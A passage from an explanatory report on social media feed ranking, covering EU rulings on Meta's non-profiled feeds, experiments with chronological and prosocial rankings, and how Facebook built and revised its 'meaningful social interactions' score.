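The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they move around the app or reopen it, and to make the option easy to reach where it wasn't. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months, and that any order should end after the Dutch election on October 29. It got an extension to December 31 and said it made the changes on January 6, 2026, although about 4% of users waited until mid-March while it fixed bugs.

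Meta also appealed. One working day before the hearing, it dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026). It still disagreed with the finding and planned to contest it in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026), issued on March 10, upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of not complying. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. All these rulings come from urgent proceedings, so a full trial could reach a different conclusion.

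The orders cover only the Netherlands, and Meta changed its apps only there, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*. Ireland matters more for the rest of the EU because Meta has its European headquarters there. On May 5, 2026, Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations, one into each app, over whether users can easily choose a non-profiled feed and whether the design steers them away from it. The regulator can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover.

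The Commission has concentrated on other problems. On July 10 it announced a preliminary finding that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breaks the DSA. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). That would change the feed most people use, whereas Article 38 only lets them opt out of it. The Commission's clearest reference to Article 38 in 2026 came in February, when it opened proceedings against the fashion retailer Shein. It said Shein must offer an easily accessible non-profiled option for each recommender system, DW reported. By late July, Fabbri notes, the Commission had not officially explained what Article 27(3) requires of a design.

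### What happens when people get a chronological feed

Platforms have tested chronological feeds by giving them to random groups of users. The best-known test is by Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. Cunningham and colleagues summarize it along with two others:

| Test | Change in use | Change in low-quality content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days and still falling | – |
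| Facebook, 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Time spent down 20% over three months | Share of untrustworthy content up 70% |
| Instagram, 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Time spent down 10% over three months | Share of untrustworthy content up 20% |
| Twitter, group started in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | Rate of "marginally abusive" posts up about 8% |

People who use a feed less may see less bad content in total even if its share rises. If the number of posts people saw on Facebook fell in line with their time there, the total amount of untrustworthy content they saw still rose by about 36% (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36). The same calculation for Instagram gives a rise of 8%. On Twitter, if the 8% increase in marginally abusive content refers to its share of posts, people saw about a third fewer such posts than other users (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67).

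These tests don't isolate the effect of removing the profile. The usual feeds also used quality scores, which may explain why they contained less untrustworthy content. A non-profiled feed could use the same scores. The chronological feeds in such tests typically weren't purely chronological, because platforms kept some quality filters and rules against repetition.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2020 tests found no effect on political attitudes. It also reports that a later experiment, which switched users between algorithmic and chronological feeds, had mixed results on engagement. So the fall in use may depend on the platform and on which feed people are used to.

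Few people choose such a feed. Research on Twitter from 2022, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. This is weak evidence that everyone else preferred the ranked feed, since defaults strongly affect what people use. The low opt-out rate also limits what the random tests can show, because most people in them had never asked for a chronological feed, and the few who do ask may benefit from it most.

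### Relief or a worse product

For someone who spends an hour a day on Facebook, a 20% fall in time spent is 12 minutes. They might have used those minutes to watch clips they would regret or to see their sister's wedding photos.

A feed of followed accounts might leave people with fewer regrets. Guo and colleagues found that recommended content was among the things people most regretted on social media, and such a feed has less of it. The feed also runs out, which gives people a natural point to stop. But Cho and colleagues found that people regretted checking this kind of feed out of habit when it had nothing new left.

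Retention data, however, make it somewhat more likely that chronological feeds are a worse product on average. In the long-running tests that platforms described to Cunningham and colleagues, people with chronological feeds came back less often, and the difference lasted for months or years. In the two-selves model, a ranked feed can drive people away by giving impulse too much control. If that had been happening, retention should eventually have been better without ranking. However, a person who has broken a habit also comes back less often.

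Usage figures alone can't settle the matter, but other measurements could:

| What to measure | Suggests relief | Suggests a worse product |
|---|---|---|
| Which visits disappear | Late-night visits and visits with no purpose | Visits to catch up with particular people or subjects |
| What people do with the time | Sleep, or something else they are glad of | Look for similar posts in another app |
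| Reaction the next day to posts they missed | Glad to have missed most of them | Wish they had seen many of them |
| Choice after a month with each feed | Keep the chronological one | Go back, and stand by it the next morning |

The test of missed posts is the most direct. A platform would work out what the ranked feed would have shown, then ask people about a random sample of those posts the next day. The test would need volunteers, because the platform would have to keep profiling people while they used a non-profiled feed. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, says platforms should limit the personal data they collect while that feed is on. Users in an audit of Twitter have already been asked which posts they wanted from each feed.

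A person can also feel relief and loss together. They might be glad to have lost nine minutes of clips but sorry to have lost three minutes of family news, in which case neither feed is what they want.

### Why removing the profile doesn't find what people want

When a post was published has little to do with how tempting or enriching it is, so a chronological feed does better than a feed based on a harmful profile and worse than one based on a helpful profile. Suppose someone would be glad to have read 20 of the 100 posts that their followed accounts published today. If they read the newest 20, they will see about four of the good ones, as they would with a random selection. An engagement ranking that favors clips might show them two, and a ranking built on good survey predictions might show them eight.

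A chronological feed doesn't use the evidence that earlier methods try to collect, which a helpful profile would have used. It orders posts by time, even if the person saved a documentary on Sunday, regretted last week's gossip or wants to learn Spanish. If the documentary's makers posted it at three in the morning, it will be far down the feed by breakfast.

The list of followed accounts does preserve some considered choices, at least for people who keep it tidy.

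A platform could improve its feed without using personal profiles by ranking posts from followed accounts by other users' average answers to "Was this worth your time?" This would favor posts that most people are glad to have seen. It would still not account for differences between people, so a Spanish lesson would rank no higher for someone learning Spanish than for anyone else.

Stated goals are harder to classify. The list of accounts someone follows is personal information, but Meta treats it as an instruction in the feed it offers in the Netherlands. A platform could argue that a list of topics the user has typed in is an instruction too. Articles 27 and 38 don't define the boundary between following instructions and profiling. If regulators allowed typed topics, a non-profiled feed could serve someone's goals without learning from their clicks, and would serve reflective interest much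 better.

### Gaming by posting more

In a chronological feed, creators can get more attention simply by posting more often. If the feed has no other rules, an account's share of it is:

Share of feed = the account's posts / all posts from followed accounts

Suppose someone follows 50 accounts. Forty-nine post once a day and one posts 20 times, so that one account fills 20/69, or 29%, of the feed. If it doubles its output, its share rises to 45%, even if the extra posts are bad. An engagement ranking would at least push those posts down once people started ignoring them.

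Other accounts then have a reason to post more too. If all 50 double their original output, each does twice the work for the same share, and a person who reads the newest 30 posts covers about five hours of the day instead of ten.

This effect is inferred from how the feed works rather than measured. The tests of chronological feeds changed what a small group of viewers saw, so creators had little reason to change their habits. Cunningham and colleagues note that the tests didn't estimate effects on creators. Readers can also unfollow an account that posts too much, which gives creators a reason to post less.

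Limiting how many posts the feed shows from each account would help, and it needs no profile. With a limit of two posts a day, the busy account would fill 2/51, or about 4%, of the feed. But that account might be a local newspaper with 20 useful stories, so users should be able to lift the limit for accounts they choose. Creators could also get around the limit by opening several accounts, though they would have to persuade people to follow each one.

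A feed ordered by total views or likes shows everyone the same list, so a group that buys enough fake likes can reach every user at once.

### Gaming by hiding the alternative

A platform that earns more from its profiled feed can offer the alternative and still make sure that few people use it, for example by resetting the choice. YouTube's design does this in several other ways, according to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the digital rights network EDRi filed with the Belgian regulator in March. Users can get non-profiled recommendations only by turning off their watch history, which also removes their list of past videos. This takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and no screen mentions that a non-profiled option exists. Afterward the home page is blank except for a prompt to turn the history back on, which takes two clicks.

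Someone trying to watch less might be happy with a blank YouTube home page, but someone who wanted recommendations without a profile gets none, and will probably conclude that feeds without profiles aren't worth having. EDRi suggests that YouTube could fill the page with popular videos and separate the choice of feed from the watch history. It points to LinkedIn, which lets people choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first" at the top of the feed.

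Platforms can also remove useful features for people who leave the profiled feed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal didn't decide whether Meta may do this, because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a claim to that complaint. A company could therefore make the non-profiled feed easy to find and permanent but unpleasant to use, then cite low use as proof that people prefer to be profiled.

Since January 2026, most Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands have been able to make a lasting choice of feed, while users in Belgium and Germany have not. Meta could publish the share of people in each country who use the non-profiled feed, and the share of those who still use it a month later. If the Dutch figures rose and the others didn't, the old design was probably keeping people from making a choice they wanted to make.

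## Testing whether a new objective leaves users better off

A new ranking score can work as its designers intended and still leave people no better off. A feed built on saves and surveys might show someone more documentaries and fewer clips, and that person might then open another app and watch clips there. To find out whether the new feed makes people better off, a platform has to compare people who get it with similar people who don't.

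### The steps of a test

1. Assign users to the new feed or the old one at random. People who choose a new feed may be unhappier with the old one, so comparing them with everyone else would confuse that difference with the feed's effect.
2. Pick a main outcome that the ranking score doesn't use, so that better predictions can't pass for a better feed.
3. Run the test long enough for people to change their habits, leave or come back.
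4. Check how creators respond once the new ranking reaches enough viewers to affect their audience.

The groups should differ only in how the software ranks their feeds. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a large experiment described below, a browser extension sent posts to the researchers' server for ranking, which delayed them by half a second. The server also handled the control group's posts, returning them unchanged after the same delay. Otherwise people might have used the new feeds less because they were slower.

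Participants may also give the answers they think researchers want. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* describes a plan to check for this by putting survey questions in the feeds of only half the people in each group.

### Why well-being is hard to move

A user-level survey asks about a person's overall experience or state, not about one item. Staff at the 2024 industry workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that ranking changes often affect answers to narrow questions but rarely to broad ones.

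| Subject of the question | What platforms found |
|---|---|
| Seeing a kind of content, such as nudity | Changing the weight on that content can change the answers directly |
| A bad experience, such as bullying | Instagram changes in 2020 reduced how severe people said the bullying was, but not how many reported it |
| Satisfaction with the platform | Most ranking changes have effects too small to detect reliably |
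| General well-being or political hostility | Effects are typically under 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. Raising one person in ten by one point and leaving everyone else unchanged would move the average by the same amount.

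When Instagram hid like counts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavorably with others fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change. Even Facebook's 2018 ranking overhaul had no detectable effect on general well-being in a survey of 100,000 people.

Well-being depends on health, work, money and family as well as on what people watch. Someone who swaps an hour of clips for a documentary may be glad of it the next day. The swap is less likely to change their answer about whether they have felt "cheerful and in good spirits" over the past two weeks, one of the five well-being questions the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used.

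One platform's staff summed up their experience as "a narrow scope works". They could reduce how often strangers made unwanted contact with teenagers but found it hard to improve teenagers' general well-being. Staff at another platform suggested asking users about a whole session, which is broader than asking about one video but narrower than asking about their lives.

### How many people a test needs

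The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting an effect of size d, at 80%. For an effect of 0.05, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect of 0.025 takes about 25,000 per group.

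These people all have to answer the final survey. If only 40% do, the platform needs to start with about 15,700 per group. It can reduce the number by also surveying people at the start and adjusting for their first answers. If first and last answers correlate at 0.7, the test needs 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many people, or about 3,200 per group who answer the final survey.

Large platforms can find this many people easily, but outside researchers can't. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit the 9,386 participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

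A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. Suppose a new feed raises well-being by 0.5 standard deviations for one user in ten and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 0.05, and detecting it in the whole population takes 6,300 people per group. But if researchers can identify the affected users in advance, perhaps by asking who often stays up late watching clips, they can test only those users and need just 63 per group. They have to name the subgroup before they see the results, because anyone who searches enough subgroups will find one that improved by chance.

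### Why the length of the test matters

YouTube once lowered the ranking scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and risen relative to a group without the change.

Facebook's test of a feed with fewer quality terms showed the reverse pattern, with activity higher after a month but lower after two years. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) made the most difference. In both cases, the feed with more low-quality content looked better in early results.

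A likely reason is that people click on a tempting headline immediately but take much longer to lose patience with an app. A short test therefore records the extra clicks but misses the people who later gradually stop using the app. However, neither company's result shows that users were better off, because both measured activity.

Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a ranking change, which fits the YouTube result. The published Facebook figures cover only one month and two years, so the reversal could have come at any time in between. A company can release a feature and still keep a small holdout group on the old version for two years. On a platform with 100 million users, 1% is a million people.

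During long tests, unhappy people leave and stop answering surveys, so the platform should count how many people leave each group and email some of them to ask why.

### How to check creators' responses

A new ranking tested on only 1% of viewers gives creators little reason to change what they make, as in the tests of chronological feeds. If the ranking no longer rewards comment bait, the test could understate its benefits, because creators might make better videos if everyone had it. The test could also miss harms, since a feed ranked by survey answers might do well until creators learned which tricks improve the answers.

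One solution is to change the feed for everyone in some regions or languages and no one in others, choosing places where creators have mostly local audiences. But people in the same region share news, weather and holidays, so their answers aren't independent. The effective number of people is:

Effective number = total people / [1 + (people per region − 1) × ρ]

The term ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between regions. With 20 regions, 10,000 people in each and a ρ of 0.01, the 200,000 participants provide about as much information as 2,000 independent people, which is far too few to detect a small change in well-being.

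A regional test is better for measuring what creators post, such as how many videos ask for comments or leave out a step so that viewers have to ask. The platform could run the test on individual users first, then by region to check whether creators' responses strengthen or undo the benefits.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Twitter's engagement ranking showed people the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that hid their ranked timeline while it collected the first ten tweets. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

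Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Many took part more than once. After the researchers removed those that failed attention checks, 1,730 surveys remained, according to the paper's 2023 preprint.

| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets (standard deviations) |
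|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility from the author toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

With "no" counted as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the average answer was 0.53 for the ranked tweets and 0.51 for the newest ones. By this standard, the ranking barely improved on recency overall and did worse for political tweets, even though Twitter's own tests had found that it kept people on the platform longer.

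Readers may reply to content they oppose and then get more of it, as may happen on X with posts that clash with people's values. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that this happens mainly to Democrats, but the explanation still needs to be tested in experiments.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten the person most wanted, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement timeline, and they made readers happier.

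But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about either side afterward did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where the engagement-ranked feed favored people's own group more than their stated preferences did. People may deliberately prefer their own political side. If so, a feed that follows their considered wishes will show them less from the other side, and asking them to reflect more won't change that.

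People might still welcome a civil tweet from an opponent. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without partisan hostility, which greatly reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. A platform could do the same, ranking posts by people's preferences and using civility only to break ties.

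The audit is good evidence that engagement ranking and stated preferences diverge on politics, but it doesn't show that a feed based on stated preferences would leave people better off, because nobody used the simulated feed. The researchers also had each person's actual answer about every tweet. A platform would have to predict most answers, and such predictions typically have a correlation of only about 0.2 with real ones.

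### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed the feeds people were using on Facebook, X and Reddit from the fall of 2024 until early 2025. Stray and colleagues assigned about 1,400 people to each of five new rankings, and about 2,700 to a control group. Research teams designed three of the rankings for a competition, and the organizers chose the other two.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5% level. In the third column, a negative number means less hostility between parties, but in the last two it means worse experiences or lower well-being.

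| Ranking | What it did | Party hostility | Experience on the platforms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
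| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The experience score came from questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen content that affected them negatively or was bad for the world. Two of the rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, and notes that it had little chance to try the rankings on users before the experiment.

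The decline probably had more to do with the kind of post added than with whether people followed its author. Both rankings added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, but so did Diverse Approval, and its effect on the score was close to zero.

As part of the fall in hostility, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that this reverses about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the US. The change is still small, since the average gap was about 40 points.

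The evidence for the decline in people's experience is stronger than the evidence for the fall in hostility. The study had ten main outcomes. If they were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. A strict correction for ten outcomes requires an estimate to be about 2.8 standard errors (a measure of its random uncertainty) from zero. The decline in experience is about 3.2 standard errors from zero, while the fall in hostility is about 2.3. However, a separate experiment on X also reduced hostility between parties, which makes the fall in hostility more believable.

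Time spent would have been a poor guide to these outcomes. It fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 (about 11%) on X. Based on engagement, X could have called the rankings a success, though the experiment found no improvement in well-being.

### What a null result means

When researchers find no statistically significant effect, the meaning of this null result depends on how large an effect they could have missed. For all five rankings combined, the 95% confidence interval for well-being runs from −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm from them is unlikely. But the data are also consistent with well-being having risen or fallen by 0.027, as much as hostility fell.

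The changes also affected only a small part of people's lives. Participants averaged about eight and a half minutes of active time a day across the three platforms on their computers, and the extension couldn't change their phone feeds. If they saw most posts on their phones, most of their social media use stayed the same.

Stray and colleagues expect that hostility would fall more if a platform adopted such rankings for everyone, because creators would adapt and less hostile users would share less hostile posts. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to make insults look like bridging posts.

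The null result also doesn't show that social media has no effect on well-being. The experiment compared two ways of ranking posts, and both groups kept using the platforms, so it couldn't measure the effect of using them.

None of the five rankings was based on reflective interest, which is the main limitation in using these results to judge that approach. The rankings were designed to reduce hostility or inform people about the news, and the researchers didn't ask whether people were glad of what they had watched or read. The experiment on ideal preferences found clear benefits, but participants answered questions about one article right after reading it.

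A better test of a reflective feed would ask a random sample of both groups each week how glad they were about the time they spent on the app the day before. It could also ask whether they stayed longer than they meant to and what they would rather have done. These questions cover things that matter to people and that the feed affects directly enough for the answers to change. The test should still measure well-being to check for harm, but a feed shouldn't have to make someone's whole life measurably better to count as an improvement.

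### A checklist for a platform's claim

When a company says that a new feed is better for its users, the claim deserves more trust if the company:

1. Registered the main outcome, the exact question and the length of the test before seeing any results.
2. Assigned people at random and reported how many left each group.
3. Measured something that the ranking score doesn't use, and didn't rely on time spent or return visits.
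4. Gave the size of the effect with its confidence interval, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect.
5. Ran the test for at least three months and kept a holdout afterward.
6. Reported results for vulnerable groups it had named in advance, such as people with eating disorders.
7. Checked whether creators changed what they made.
8. Published every outcome it had registered, including those that got worse.
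9. Let outside researchers check the data.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge meets many of these standards. The study's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed the ten main outcomes and the survey questions before the first feeds changed. The paper then explains each departure from that plan, such as dropping one measure of engagement because a software fault had spoiled the data. But the registration's field for the smallest detectable effect is blank, so readers have to work out how large an effect the null results rule out.

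Outside access is the hardest standard to meet without a company's help. Milli and colleagues have shared their data and code with other researchers, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge plans to release anonymized data. But browser extensions reach only volunteers, and only the feeds they see on their computers, and much of what outsiders know about Facebook's internal tests comes from leaked documents. A company that wants people to believe its results could let independent researchers choose the survey questions, survey a random sample of its users and publish the answers without needing its approval.

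## How companies adopted "time well spent" measures

"Time well spent" began as an attempt to change what technology companies measure, and some of the largest of them later repeated it as a slogan. A company can test carefully and still measure the wrong thing, so whether its adoption of the idea was meaningful depends on what it measured, what entered the ranking score and what happened to users.

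### What the movement wanted to measure

The campaign started with Tristan Harris, then a designer at Google. In a 2013 slide presentation, *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users’ Attention*, he argued that apps exploit known human weaknesses, such as misjudging how long something will take. He described the button "Watch a related video" as an offer to stay up until two or three in the morning and regret it. Harris sent the slides to about ten colleagues. The next morning 150 people had them open at once, and Google's co-founder Larry Page heard about them in three meetings that day, according to STVP's *Questioning What You Do* (2024).

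Harris's 2013 remedies mostly addressed interruptions. He wanted Google to bundle notifications and put small obstacles in front of temptations, but he didn't propose a measure of success.

The measure came from Couchsurfing, a website that matches travelers with people offering a free couch. Joe Edelman developed its metrics, and later coined "Time Well Spent" as the name for a family of them, according to RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman*. Harris described the Couchsurfing measure in a TED talk, transcribed on Amara. The company estimated how many hours a host and guest had spent together, asked both how positive the experience had been, and subtracted the time they had spent on the website:

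Net good hours = hours together that people rated as positive − hours spent on the site

Suppose a guest and host enjoy 12 hours together after spending a combined three hours searching and writing messages on the site. The site gets credit for nine hours. Its score falls if it makes them search for longer, whereas most websites' scores would rise with the extra time.

The formula doesn't establish Harris's claim that these hours would never have existed without Couchsurfing. The guest might have had 12 equally good hours with people at a hostel. A true net figure would require comparing Couchsurfing users with similar travelers who didn't use the site.

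The formula also needs changing for a feed, where some of the time people spend is what they came for. Harris suggested that a social network about cooking could count the cooking nights it led to and the articles people were glad they had read, then subtract the articles they weren't glad they had read and the scrolling they disliked. Under a rule like this, an evening with an hour of regretted clips and a valued 20-minute documentary would score −40 minutes. YouTube's valued watchtime would score the same evening +20, because it ignores poorly rated time instead of subtracting it. If a company added another hour of regretted clips, the first score would fall and the second would stay the same.

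Edelman wanted to go further and ask why people valued their time. In Values-Based Data Science & Design, he distinguishes values from goals and preferences, and recommends interviews and surveys that help people separate their motives. Finishing a Spanish course is a goal, for example, and liking short lessons is a preference. The value behind both might be talking openly with a grandmother who speaks only Spanish. A recommender given only the goal could keep offering grammar drills, while one given the value might suggest that the learner call her. These interviews take much more effort than a star rating, and it's hard to see how a platform could conduct them with more than a small panel.

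By October 2015, Harris was proposing a certification for technology, like organic labels on food, with a rating that measured "Time Well Spent" instead of "Time Spent" (*An ethical attention economy*). He left Google in 2016 to work on a nonprofit initiative called Time Well Spent, which later became the Center for Humane Technology. Edelman, a co-founder, dates their collaboration to around 2012. In Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Rebuilding Society on Meaning*, he says he was naive to think better metrics might fix the industry. He now thinks the deeper problem is that modern societies are good at providing individual experiences but bad at providing shared ones.

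*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) suggests a simpler version of the measure, which doesn't require a theory of values. People would see a summary of what a system recommended to them over the past month and how they used it, have time to reflect, and then say how well it matched their goals.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg adopted "time well spent" as a design goal for Facebook, according to a biography of Harris from Deutsche Telekom. Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passively watching videos or reading articles. He said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had argued, based on research, that people's health and happiness depend heavily on the strength of their relationships.

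He also made a business case to investors, saying that people who care about something are willing to see ads to experience it (Fortune, 2018) and that time spent interacting with people in the News Feed was more profitable (WSHU, 2018). Leaked documents describe a more urgent motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

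Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, employees had a little over a month to set its weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback were meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write.

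| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Facebook used the points to measure how well the feed was doing, and it ranked posts higher if they seemed likely to earn points.

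If interactions between friends count in full, a wedding photo with 50 likes and one long comment from friends scores 50 + 30 = 80 points. A news story with ten long comments between strangers scores 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90, even if they are all insults.

The survey was a serious attempt to find out what people value, but the weights only partly followed it. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than how, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Yet a reshare with no added text counted five times as much as a like. The weights also drew on the experiments, which measured what gets people to post more, and the interactions that do so aren't necessarily the ones people find meaningful. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document describing the surveys didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

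In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical impact. The number of words in a comment is not a reliable sign of any of these impacts.

The relationship multipliers had a weakness too. In a May 2018 presentation, one Facebook employee argued that ranking had changed what it means to add a friend. Because the feed hides most posts from people who share few interests with a user, adding them has almost no downside, and friending comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that other employees disagreed. If the argument is right, friend lists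 had already become weaker evidence of closeness by the time Facebook began to rely on them.

### What happened to users

Facebook tested the change against a holdout in 2018. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking. If 200 people in every 1,000 had given the top answer before, 201 would have given it afterward. Later comparisons of satisfaction, relevance and whether the feed showed people who mattered to the user gave results that were barely significant or not significant.

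The 100,000-person survey that found no effect on well-being compared people who had the new ranking with a group that had kept the old one for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. It would have been less sensitive if the group with the old ranking was smaller. Either way, the result is strong evidence against any large average benefit to well-being, which Zuckerberg had given as the reason for the change.

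The comparison could have missed harm, though. People in the holdout had the old ranking, but they saw posts from publishers and politicians who were adapting to the new one. If those posts got nastier, both groups saw them, and the difference between the groups would understate the damage.

There is good evidence that creators adapted. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook in the fall of 2018 about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so Peretti had a reason to complain, but Facebook's researchers then found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more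 negative. They found the same pattern when they examined 13 other popular publishers and domains. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm.

Some of the change worked as intended. According to one internal memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than material from distant acquaintances, and people found it more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of weighting comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. In Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen, which seems to conflict with the small rise in top satisfaction scores. Both could be true if the change pleased a few people and annoyed many, or if the decline had other causes.

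The results were better for the business, as the fall in comments slowed and daily use mostly improved. When Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, it considered adding more recommended video there. By September 2018 it was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. So, to increase usage, Facebook began moving back toward video, which Zuckerberg had said might not be good for people.

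### How Facebook corrected the score

Several of the corrections moved the feed closer to what Harris had proposed. In 2019 the company began surveying people about which links were worth their time, then extended the question to photos and videos, according to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019). It also asked which friends they were closest to, how interested they were in a given Page's posts and how important a given group was to them, and used the answers in ranking. Unlike the original points, these answers were people's own judgments about particular people and posts.

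Facebook took longer to correct the points themselves. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that it cut the weight of a reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and then to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 Facebook set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push up posts and which had been worth 15 likes each.

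Employees had proposed lower weights for some reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". The signal was clearly ambiguous well before then. Zuckerberg had once encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, although each click led the software to show more of the same. When the team chose between a weight of zero and half a point in July 2020, it asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

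After the weight on the "angry" reaction went to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall. This was partly because "angry" clicks were relatively rare. People clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the "angry" clicks would have earned only about 2 billion points, while "love" earned 55 billion. They added little to the total, even though they mattered a lot for the posts that attracted them.

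Removing points worked better than trying to push bad posts down afterward. Facebook's usual penalty could cut a post's score in half. The average score was a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even with half their score.

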